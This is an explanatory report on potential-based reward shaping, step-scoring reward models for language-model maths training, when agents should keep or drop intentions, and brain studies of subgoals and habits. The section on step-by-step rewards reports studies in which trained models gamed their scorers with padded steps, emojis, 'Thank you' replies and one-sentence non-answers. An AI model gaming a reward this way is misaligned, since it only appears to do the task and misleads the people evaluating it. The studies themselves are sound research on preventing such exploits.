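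Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot learning to run. They rewarded the robot for staying upright, keeping its body at a certain height and moving its legs symmetrically, either directly at each time step or through changes in potential. The potential-based bonuses made learning only slightly faster. Their main advantage was that they still worked when the researchers made them larger or smaller, so they were much easier to tune.

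Jeon and colleagues found that learning could become unstable when the bonus included the discount factor, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. The terms then no longer cancel exactly if the agent still discounts its rewards. In the ladder example, each loop would earn 3.33 − 3 = 0.33, and repeating it forever would be worth about 1.75. That is too little to tempt the woman away from the fruit, but the guarantee no longer holds. (The reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed, the drop in an animal's drive, also leaves out the discount. With the discount included, every path would be worth the same to the animal, so it would have no reason to stay near its set points.)

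Φ may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training, and cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026), however, recommends a fixed potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential and the policy change together. The sum along a path suggests how both can be right, since its terms still cancel if the agent loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered. For example, if Φ for holding the ladder rises from 3.33 to 5 while the woman is holding it, she should still lose only 3.33 when she puts it down.

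### Step-by-step rewards for language models

Researchers have run into these problems while training language models to answer mathematical questions. A program can check the final answer, but a solution may contain many steps, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. A *process reward model* is a second network that scores each step. Some of these networks estimate the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and there is no discounting, this probability is J.

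Adding up the scores is the simplest way to use them, but it rewards the language model for the level of J at every step rather than for changes in J. A longer solution can therefore earn more without getting any closer to the answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that models can exploit rewards for individual steps. They trained a small language model with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. Its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems fell from 24.9 per cent to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data, while a model rewarded only for correct answers reached 30.6 per cent after five passes. The model rewarded for steps had learned to write large numbers of pointless ones, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, these steps brought its total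 reward to 146.

Gao and colleagues then set the reward for each step to its own score minus the next step's score. These rewards add up to the score of the first step, which is at most 1 however long the solution is. The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from the bonus in Ng and colleagues' theorem, but it still removed the incentive to add steps. Together with a cap on high scores, it raised accuracy to 31.4 per cent. The two changes prevented the damage, but the step scores improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

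Some newer methods follow the theorem more closely. *TACO* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. The paper treats the theorem as support for this design but not as a full guarantee, partly because the probability is an estimate. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also uses differences between scores, and these differences add up to the score of the finished response. According to Grześ's analysis, a score that remains at the end can change which response is best.

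Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a different way to stop models from raising their scores by adding steps. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem, which scored well, instead of solving it. They then scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so that adding good steps could not raise the total. Trained this way, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 49.3 per cent on five sets of problems, up from 39.5 per cent before training. Training with only final-answer checks gave 48.3 per cent. On one of the sets, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training with answer checks in about 30 per cent of the time.

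Even so, the model began to exploit the step scores after 270 updates. It wrote irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the scoring network rated them highly. Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3 per cent. But answer checks can fail too. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, the checker accepted some long, repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

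In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using step scores without checking the answers. With one scoring network, they used only the score of the last step, and the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With another, they used the lowest step score, much as Cheng and colleagues did, and the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 updates while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which received the maximum score because it contained no mathematical error.

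In both cases, the model could not increase its reward by adding steps, so the problem was the scores themselves. Tiwari and colleagues tested this for the first network by rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, which removed 43 per cent of the gain from training. Much of what the model had learned was therefore a style that the network scored highly. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, which may have left it little else to learn.

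Step-by-step judgments can work without known answers, though. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a reviewing model to explain whether each step of a solution was correct and then give an overall verdict, without ever giving it the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded according to this verdict averaged 47.4 per cent on six sets of problems, compared with 43.9 per cent for one rewarded for matching the known answers.

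Rahman and colleagues first had to close several loopholes. Some models got full marks by adding an unrelated solved problem to the end of their answer, which the researchers stopped by allowing only one final answer with nothing after it. Other models exploited a reward that gave 40 per cent of its weight to the fraction of correct steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 from that part of the reward. If the model splits the correct steps into 19 smaller ones, it earns 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38 with the same mistake. Under a rule that divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. Rewarding only the overall verdict removed the incentives to split or merge steps.

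Rahman and colleagues may have succeeded partly because their reviewing model wrote out its reasons and had twice as many parameters as the model it was judging. They had also trained their language model on worked solutions first, so it could already solve about a third of the test problems. Tiwari and colleagues' model produced almost no correct solutions at the start, so the reward had little to reinforce.

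## When should an agent drop or keep an intention?

A subgoal can be well chosen and still stop being worth pursuing before the agent reaches it. For example, there is no reason to fetch the ladder once the wind has shaken the fruit down. Yet people make plans in the morning and follow them in the afternoon without reconsidering them. It is hard to see why the hungry woman would need such intentions, since at every step she could choose the course of action that now has the highest J. She would carry on whenever that was best without having committed to it, and a commitment would only hold her back when something else was better.

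### Commitment and the cost of thinking

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known answer in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. People have limited time to think, and they would get little done if they weighed every option at every moment. An intention settles one question so that they can move on to the next. It also lets people coordinate. If the woman tells a neighbour that she is fetching the ladder, the neighbour can find a basket.

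*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes intentions, in Bratman's sense, as partial plans the agent is committed to carrying out. Because the plan is partial, the agent still has to work out details, such as how to get a ladder through a shed door. If one attempt fails, the agent tries another. An intention also rules out options that conflict with it. A summary of *Intention Is Choice With Commitment* illustrates this with a cook who has only one egg. The cook may want both a hard-boiled egg and an omelette, but cannot rationally intend to make both.

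Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned Bratman's account into formal logic. They specified how committed an agent is by stating the conditions under which it may drop a goal. An agent with what they called *fanatical* commitment keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a *relativized* commitment can also drop the goal when it no longer believes the reason for the goal holds.

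The ladder example shows why the reason for an intention matters. After the fruit falls, the woman doesn't yet have the ladder and could still get it, so under a fanatical commitment she would continue to the shed. If she intends to fetch the ladder only because the fruit is out of reach, she can give up once she sees it on the ground. But suppose the fruit stays on the branch and a passer-by offers her a bowl of peaches. The fruit is still out of reach, so none of these conditions for stopping is met, although the peaches may be better. She would have to make the absence of a better offer part of her reason, and then keep checking for offers.

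Reconsidering an intention delays the reward. Suppose she is holding the ladder, which is worth 9, and reconsidering takes one step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delay alone lowers that value to 8.1. Let q be the chance that she finds a better option, and G the amount by which it beats carrying on to get the fruit. Reconsidering is worth 0.9 × (9 + qG), which exceeds 9 only if qG is greater than 1. The better option must therefore beat carrying on by more than 10 if the chance of finding it is one in ten, but only by more than 2 if the chance is one in two.

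### Bold and cautious agents

Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world for studying this trade-off and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot acts in surroundings that change unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for the robot to decide when to think would depend largely on its environment.

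Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simplified Tileworld. Holes appear on a grid, each with a score and a limited lifetime, and the agent earns the score by reaching a hole before it disappears. The world keeps changing while the agent plans its route. They measured what share of the available points each agent collected as they varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering. A *bold* agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

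Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Longer planning times shifted the advantage back towards bold agents.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its mind, but it can't know that in advance. Instead, it can watch for a few events that suggest its plan may need to change. Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when they replanned whenever their target hole disappeared. This is close to a relativized commitment, since the agent keeps its plan by default but notices when the reason for it is gone.

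### When thinking is free

If reconsidering costs nothing and the agent knows the right values, boldness has no advantage in carrying out a plan. Sutton and colleagues proved this for options (packaged courses of action). Suppose an agent is in state s, partway through option o. Let Q(s, o) be the value of finishing the option and then continuing as usual, and let V(s) be the value of choosing a new option now. The agent interrupts the option whenever

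Q(s, o) < V(s)

They prove that an agent following this rule does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes its options, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting one.

To see why, imagine that the agent interrupts only once and then finishes everything it starts. When it interrupts, its expected value rises from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same argument applies to each later interruption.

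Suppose the fruit falls when the woman is two steps from the tree and has six steps of the ladder errand left. Finishing the errand and then eating is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.3. Turning back is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so she should turn back.

Interrupting an option can help even when nothing unexpected happens. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven landmarks, with an option for walking to each. Reaching every landmark takes 600 steps. An agent that switches to the next landmark as soon as that looks better cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, while the shortest route takes 425. In another example, an object has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1, and another can take it from anywhere past 0.5 to rest at 2. If the first option runs to completion, the object brakes almost to a halt halfway and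 the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it takes 121.

The agent already calculates the values it needs when it chooses its options, so Sutton and colleagues called the improvement "nearly free". Even an agent that switches at every step benefits from options, because they can make those values much quicker to find. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the method to agents that maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total.

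### Learning to make use of second thoughts

The interruption rule uses values calculated on the assumption that the agent will finish every option it starts. An agent that uses these values can improve how it carries out its plans, but it may have chosen the wrong plans. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a small grid to separate the loss caused by poor execution from the loss caused by choosing the wrong plans.

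An obstacle fills the middle of the grid, so the agent must reach the goal through a left or a right corridor. The left route is 12 moves long and the right route is 14, and each move has a reward of −1. The agent always picks a square five moves away as its next subgoal. Each route passes through a corner where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of a free jump. The jump on the left moves it two squares up the corridor, while the jump on the right moves it eight squares, to the far end.

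An agent that must finish each subgoal gains nothing from either jump. The left jump takes it one square past its first subgoal and the right jump takes it four squares past, so it has to walk back in both cases. It needs 12 moves on the left and 14 on the right, so it learns to go left.

If this agent may choose a new subgoal at every step, it no longer walks back after the jump. This saves two moves half the time, so its average falls to 11 moves. But it still goes left, because it learned its route while it had to finish its subgoals.

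An agent trained to choose again at every step learns to go right. It reaches the corner in one move. If it gets the jump, it is five moves from the goal. If not, it steps away from the corner and back again, which takes two moves and gives it another chance at the jump. It fails once on average before it succeeds, so the average trip takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves. If the same agent is then forced to finish its subgoals, it needs the full 14.

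| | Must finish each subgoal | May choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish subgoals | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to choose again | −14 | −8 |

Freedom to reconsider therefore saves the agent one move if it trained without that freedom and four if it trained with it. It also changes which route is worth taking, since the right corridor is a good choice only if the agent can reconsider after the jump. Liu and Jing argue that Sutton and colleagues identified the loss from how an agent carries out its choices but overlooked the loss from what it learns to choose.

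They found both losses in larger tests. In a grid of four rooms, they replaced a third of the agent's moves with a move to a randomly chosen neighbouring square. Agents with eight options took 28.9 steps on average when they had to finish each option, and 23.4 when they could choose again at every step. Agents trained to choose again at every step took 16.8. The benefit was smaller when less went wrong. Letting a simulated robot reconsider raised its success rate from 49 to 72 per cent in a navigation task with random disturbances, but only from 92 to 94 per cent in the ordinary version.

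### Why an agent may still need to finish things

Liu and Jing also trained agents that chose a new option at every step from the beginning of training. These agents learned poorly, partly because commitment helps an agent explore. An agent that moves left or right along a line, choosing a direction at random at every step, will typically be about 10 squares from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it will typically be about 32 squares away.

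Constant switching also makes it harder for the agent to learn its subtasks from experience. Suppose the woman starts walking to the shed, switches to picking berries, and happens to end up at the shed anyway. She learns little about how well her method of walking there works, because she chose some of the steps in order to pick berries. She may also never complete the subtask, and so never find out what completing it is worth.

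The most successful agents in the four-room tests usually combined the two ways of acting. They finished their options while gathering experience, but used that experience to estimate the value of choosing again at every step. Once trained, they acted on those estimates and reconsidered freely. (Not every setting favoured this method. With eight options and half the moves randomised, agents that learned in two separate stages did slightly better.)

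Reconsidering can also do harm even after training, when the agent's values are correct and thinking uses no resources. Liu and Jing proved that choosing again at every step is best for an agent with two levels, provided that the upper level's policy was optimal for the way it was originally carried out. With more levels, their result also requires that the top level can directly choose any subtask available to the levels below it. They give a counterexample showing that the result can fail without this condition.

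In the shed example, the front door leads to fruit worth 10 and the back door leads to berries worth 5. Suppose the woman's top level can choose only "leave the shed". A middle level then picks a door by counting only the steps to get out. It picks the front door because that is nearer, and the bottom level starts walking. Then a rake falls across her path, which leaves the front door three steps away and the back door two.

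If she finishes what she started, she gets 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3. If the top level takes back control, it can only choose "leave the shed" again, and the middle level now picks the back door, which is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.1. The old intention was better than anything the top level could get by starting again. Reconsidering would do no harm if the top level could choose the front door itself.

An agent can have a reason to keep an intention even when thinking takes no time or effort, if reconsidering would let a part of itself with a different goal make the choice.

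### People who persist too long

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people in laboratory tasks tend to stay with a chosen goal longer than would earn them the most. People become attached to a goal even before they have put time or money into it, so the familiar explanation, that they continue because of what they have already invested (the sunk-cost effect), is incomplete. In one experiment, people chose between two goals and learned the costs of each either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stay with their first choice, although they had not yet started work on it. Children did the same.

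People who can switch between goals over a long period are biased towards those they have already made progress on, even when another goal would be a better choice.

Holton and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs, in which participants worked step by step towards a goal. The values of that goal and its alternatives changed independently, and participants received information about them as they worked. Sometimes they should have switched goals. They paid less and less attention to the alternatives as they went on, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed people were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the other goals. This looks like the kind of intention Bratman described, which keeps other options out of consideration while the agent continues to track its own success.

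Whether such persistence is a mistake depends partly on whether one counts the effort of thinking. Laboratory scores usually leave it out, so they make a bold agent look worse than it may be in ordinary life. Holton and colleagues also point out that people often change how they pursue a goal but stubbornly keep the goal itself. Someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to a second shop for the pasta instead of cooking something else. The effort of switching between tasks can't fully explain this, because the new plan takes effort too.

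Another reason to keep an intention is that preferences can change as a reward gets closer. Suppose a man divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of steps until he gets it. Berries worth 5 are ten steps away, and fruit worth 10 is thirteen steps away. At the start, the berries are worth 5/11 = 0.45 to him and the fruit 10/14 = 0.71, so he sets out for the fruit. When he reaches the berries, they are worth 5, and the fruit, three steps away, is worth 10/4 = 2.5. If he reconsiders then, he will stop and eat the berries.

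Psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. With a fixed discount factor, getting closer to the two rewards would raise their values in the same proportion, so his preference would not reverse. The interruption theorem assumes a fixed factor, so it doesn't apply to him. But ignoring the berries helps him only if his earlier preference was the better one, and the theory of discounting doesn't establish which preference was better.

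Goals can also supply motivation that the original reasons do not. In an example Holton and colleagues take from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people may start a game of football for the exercise or the company, but during the game they want to score. Players would struggle to choose each pass by its effect on their health and friendships, so trying to win is a useful substitute. But the desire to win can also keep someone playing after the game has stopped being good for them.

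### Value before and after choosing

Randall O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, proposed that the brain evaluates things differently before and after it adopts a goal. During *goal selection*, people weigh pros and cons carefully and may find it hard to commit. In the *goal engaged* state, they value their actions mainly by progress towards the goal. Each bit of progress releases dopamine, which reinforces the actions that led to it. This would explain why someone can agonise over which task to start and then spend hours on solitaire.

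In this report's terms, people would choose a goal by estimating J and then pursue it for something like a pseudo-reward for progress. Their utility function need not change when they move from choosing to pursuing. Holton and colleagues' experiment fits this idea because participants became less sensitive to better alternatives after choosing a goal. But the result could also come from a filter that keeps the alternatives out of mind without adding any value to the chosen goal. Committed participants reported the alternatives poorly, which suggests that filtering is at least part of the explanation.

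O'Reilly and colleagues built a computer model of the brain areas involved and showed that their mechanism could work. But they motivated the theory largely with observations from daily life, so the model is not strong evidence that people have two distinct ways of valuing things.

In this theory, people can still give up. A long period without progress is unpleasant and leads them to re-examine their plan first and eventually their goal, which they abandon much less readily. They also keep learning about the pursuit's drawbacks, even while this knowledge has little effect on what they do. For example, someone may sit through a bad film to the end and then refuse to watch the sequel.

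## Do brains keep subgoals apart from final rewards?

If people pursue a chosen goal for something like a pseudo-reward, as O'Reilly and colleagues proposed, their brains should respond to news about a subgoal even when it doesn't affect the final reward. This is hard to test because news about a subgoal usually bears on the final reward too. When the hungry woman finds the shed locked, she is further from both the ladder and the fruit.

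### A package that jumps

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated subgoals from final rewards with a video game. The player steers a truck to a package and then takes the package to a house. On some deliveries, the package jumps to a new place before the truck reaches it. The researchers chose the new place so that the lengths of the two legs changed but the whole route, from truck to package to house, stayed the same length.

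Suppose the package is 4 steps from the truck and 6 from the house, a delivery is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The delivery is 10 steps away, so its discounted value is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. If the package jumps to a place 7 steps from the truck and 3 from the house, the total distance and the value stay the same, so an ordinary learner has no prediction error. A hierarchical learner also keeps a separate value for reaching the package. With a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching it, that value falls from 0.9⁴ = 0.66 to 0.9⁷ = 0.48, a negative error of 0.18. If the package instead jumped to a place 2 steps from the truck, the value would rise to 0.9² = 0.81, a positive error of 0.15.

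In the first experiment, nine people played for an hour with electrodes on their scalps. On a third of deliveries, the package jumped further from the truck. On another third, it jumped to a new spot at the same distance, which let the researchers subtract the effect of seeing it move. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the jump, the voltage at the top of the head was lower when the package had moved further away. Unexpected losses produce a similar dip in the same area, but that dip usually peaks earlier.

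Thirty other people then played in a brain scanner, with jumps that increased the distance by varying amounts. The larger the predicted error, the more active the anterior cingulate cortex became. This region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes also responds to unexpected losses. The anterior insula showed the same pattern, and the pattern remained in both regions after the researchers accounted for how far the package had moved across the screen. In a second scanning study, 14 people saw the package jump closer. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpected rewards, rose with the size of the predicted error, but activity in the left one did not.

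A jump also attracts attention, which might explain some of these responses. But shifts of attention usually raise the voltage at that point on the scalp, and activity in the brain regions that direct the eyes did not follow the predicted errors.

A more serious possibility is that players found it rewarding to pick up the package. An ordinary learner with no subgoals would then have a prediction error too. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this by letting 22 people choose between two packages. If picking one up were rewarding, and people discount later rewards, they should prefer the nearer package when both routes have the same total length.

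They did not. In a statistical model of their choices, total distance had a coefficient of −7.6, so people strongly preferred shorter routes. The coefficient for distance to the package was −0.16, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.43, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least this large 43 per cent of the time). This suggests that the subgoal carried no reward of its own.

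This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Both options included one pickup, so a reward for it would favour the nearer package only if people discounted noticeably over a few seconds. The truck turned to face a random direction after every move, so people may have avoided long routes because steering was hard work. In that case, a pickup reward would have added the same amount to both options and had no effect on the choice.

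### Two keys that pay the same

A better test would let people succeed at a subgoal more often with one option than with the other. *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making* (Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues, 2019) describes such a test, which used two keys and two kinds of locked box. The first key opened its box 70 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of those open boxes contained money. The second key opened its box 30 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those open boxes contained money. Each key therefore led to money on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of attempts.

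If money is worth 1 and opening a box is worth w in itself, the first key is worth 0.21 + 0.7w and the second 0.21 + 0.3w. Someone who cares only about money should be indifferent between the keys, while someone for whom w is positive should prefer the first. Dietterich's taxi method would assign both keys the same value, because it leaves pseudo-rewards out of the value of the whole task.

Twenty people made these choices in a scanner, and on average they chose the first key 58 per cent of the time. This rose from 54 per cent in the first half, which could have been chance, to 62 per cent in the second. Eight people clearly preferred the first key, and nobody clearly preferred the other. On other trials everyone had to use each key equally often, so the preference did not come from having tried one key more.

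Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, tracked prediction errors about money and about whether the box would open. The more strongly a person's striatum responded to errors about the box relative to errors about money, the more that person preferred the first key (a correlation of 0.57). Neither response alone predicted the preference, and 20 people is a small sample for this kind of correlation.

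The same preference appeared in 19 other people who saw arbitrary symbols instead of keys and locks, so it doesn't depend on past experience with keys and locks. Wanting to know the result early doesn't explain it either. The second key was better for that, because it left its box locked 70 per cent of the time, which told people at once that they had won nothing.

Mas-Herrero and colleagues point out that the preference cost people nothing, because both keys paid equally. A very small w would be enough to break a tie, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone would give up money to open more boxes. They describe how such a bias could lead to worse choices in daily life. A visitor going to a conference might take the bus that stops outside the hotel, because catching it completes a subgoal right away, and then walk for ten minutes. A bus from a stop ten minutes away would get them there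 sooner.

### What did not replicate

Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues (2019), in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, used the delivery game again with larger groups. They first scanned 30 people and found that the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, became more active when the package jumped closer to the truck. But the 2011 study had found more activity there when the package jumped further away.

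This region seems to respond to the size of a surprise about the subgoal, regardless of whether the surprise is good or bad. A learner needs to know which it was to decide whether to repeat an action. The researchers suggested that the signal may instead control how much the brain learns from an event. They also suggested that the region may track how close the package is to the house, rather than how close the truck is to the package.

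The nucleus accumbens did not respond to the closer jumps. The 2011 study's 14-person experiment had tested good news about the subgoal and reported a response in the right accumbens, so that result failed to replicate in a group twice the size. The two groups may overlap, since the papers give the same ages and scanning times for them. The follow-up presents its result as agreeing with the 2011 study and wrongly says that the earlier work had examined only bad news about the subgoal. The amygdala did not respond either, but its 2011 response was to bad news, so the follow-up did not repeat that test.

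In the second experiment, with 40 people, each jump changed both the distance to the package and the total distance. The researchers expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both changes, but it responded only to the change in total distance. They found no response to the subgoal even when they relaxed their statistical threshold. The two changes were moderately correlated, which made a separate response harder to detect. The researchers also suggested that people attend to the subgoal only when the main goal is unaffected.

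If so, the brain doesn't always compute both errors at once the way some hierarchical learning algorithms do, though other experiments suggest that it can. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which 28 people chose one of two casinos and then played two of its four slot machines. They won 10 cents if their points from the two machines reached a target.

Suppose the target is 6 points and the first machine gives 4. If a player expects 4 from the second machine but gets only 2, that is still enough to win. The points and the result appear together, so the player has a negative prediction error about the machine and a positive one about the casino at the same time. Activity in the ventral striatum varied with both kinds of error.

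Shahnazian, Shulver and Holroyd (2018), in *Electrophysiological responses of medial prefrontal cortex to feedback at different levels*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people as they played a similar game. A signal usually linked to reward prediction errors followed the points from the machines. To the researchers' surprise, it did not follow the money. They got the same result in a second experiment. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) found scalp signals that reflect several prediction errors at once.

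Most of these experiments found some response to subgoals, which is reasonable evidence that people's brains track them. The results differ on where the response occurs, whether it separates good news from bad, and what happens when the main goal changes too. In the casino games, the points also helped determine the money, so some of the response to points could be an ordinary prediction about reward. The delivery game avoids that problem, but it is also the game in which the responses changed from one study to the next.

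### Pressing for food that is no longer wanted

Researchers can also find out what an action is for by changing the value of its result. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the standard experiment, called *outcome devaluation*. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets undesirable to half the rats, either by letting them eat pellets until they are full or by pairing the pellets with illness. The other rats go through the same procedure with a different food. All the rats then get the lever back, but it no longer delivers anything.

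The rats get no pellets during the test because they could otherwise discover then that pressing now leads to something bad. Without pellets, a rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. Psychologists call pressing *goal-directed* if it falls when the rat no longer wants the food. If the rat presses as much as rats whose food is still good, they call the pressing a *habit*.

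A controller could behave either way. Suppose a pellet was worth 10 during training and is worth −5 after the illness. A controller that consults its Model predicts a pellet, scores it at −5 and leaves the lever alone. A controller that relies on a stored value for pressing will still press, because the value stays at 10 until it has pressed and received a bad pellet. Or it may have no stored value, only a learned tendency to press when it sees the lever. In both of these cases, U has changed but the behaviour has not, so a rat with a habit may keep pressing for pellets it would refuse to eat.

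Training is supposed to turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) credits this discovery to Adams, whose rats pressed less for devalued food after moderate training but not after overtraining. The shift makes sense if working out an action's consequences takes time and effort, because an animal gains little by doing it again for an action that has been right hundreds of times.

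Recent animal experiments follow much the same design, often comparing each animal's behaviour across conditions. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

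But long training does not always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol over at least 100 sessions. The experimenters tested them after 50 sessions and again at the end, letting them drink either alcohol or sugar water beforehand. Both times, the rats pressed the lever much less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar water (p < 0.001), and the extra sessions made no significant difference (p = 0.16). As training went on, some rats became less sensitive to this devaluation of alcohol and others became more so.

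The type of action seems to matter too. After long training on two tasks, rats have kept pressing a lever for devalued food but pulled a chain less often. Repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, but we can't reliably tell whether it has from the number of repetitions.

### Do people form habits in the same way?

The best-known evidence in people comes from an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, which *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews in detail. People learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing, much like the overtrained rats.

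Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them. Two later studies, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But in both studies, most people barely changed their behaviour after eating the snack, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough.

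Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had a simpler explanation. People who have just eaten too many crisps know they don't have to eat the next packet immediately, so they may keep pressing to get crisps to take home, which would be goal-directed.

To rule this out, they replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told people that one of the two would now cost them money. The 107 participants pressed much less for it, and the amount of training made no significant difference. A statistical procedure sorted participants into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. The first group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one, the opposite of what one would expect if practice created habits.

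People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued item as more pleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the instruction. The researchers found a similar link when they reanalysed the two snack studies. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so poor devaluation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

None of this shows that people lack habits. Telling people that gold now costs money is likely to make them stop and think, which could override an existing habit. When experimenters force people to respond very quickly, old responses reappear, but the same people choose correctly when they have more time. People may form habits much as rats do but be better at overriding them, in which case a test without time pressure will usually miss those habits.

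### Rewards made out of nothing

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied goals that, unlike food and money, had no value to participants before the experiment. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct choice earned a point. In others, participants saw two abstract patterns before each choice, one labeled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and a correct choice produced the goal pattern.

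People could learn from these patterns, although they had no value beyond being labelled as goals. But people learned better from points, even when the same pattern was the goal throughout a block. In a group of 54 people, performance fell further as the number of different goal patterns in a block rose from one to four. They recognised the goal patterns as reliably as they recognised points, so the difficulty was not in telling whether they had succeeded. Molinaro and Collins think holding an arbitrary goal in mind uses working memory needed for learning.

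In a second experiment, people learned better when a simple rule identified their goals. The 51 participants had eight coloured shapes as possible outcomes, four of which were goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, for example when all of them were filled in. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They saw each goal equally often in both cases. The researchers suggest that people compress a set of goals into a rule, move it into long-term memory and then apply it with little effort. They compare this to what philosophers call *value capture*, in which someone adopts a simple measure of success and loses sight of the richer values it stood for.

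These experiments measured only behaviour. *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety* (2025) examined how the brain learns to value safety that an animal brings about by its own actions. Safety has no taste or smell, so the brain has to infer it. The study found that a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens makes this safety motivating. But safety matters to an animal because it means avoiding harm, which presumably counts directly in U. A labelled abstract pattern is a purer case of a goal with no reward of its own, and the brain may handle it differently.

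### Means that become ends

In another of Molinaro and Collins's experiments, the goal patterns stayed the same throughout. People learned slowly from them at first but eventually did about as well as they did with points. They also came to like the goal patterns more than the others, although they had started out neutral.

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, which he called *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a sailor who first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Another was a craftsman who takes great care over his work even when his income and reputation no longer depend on it.

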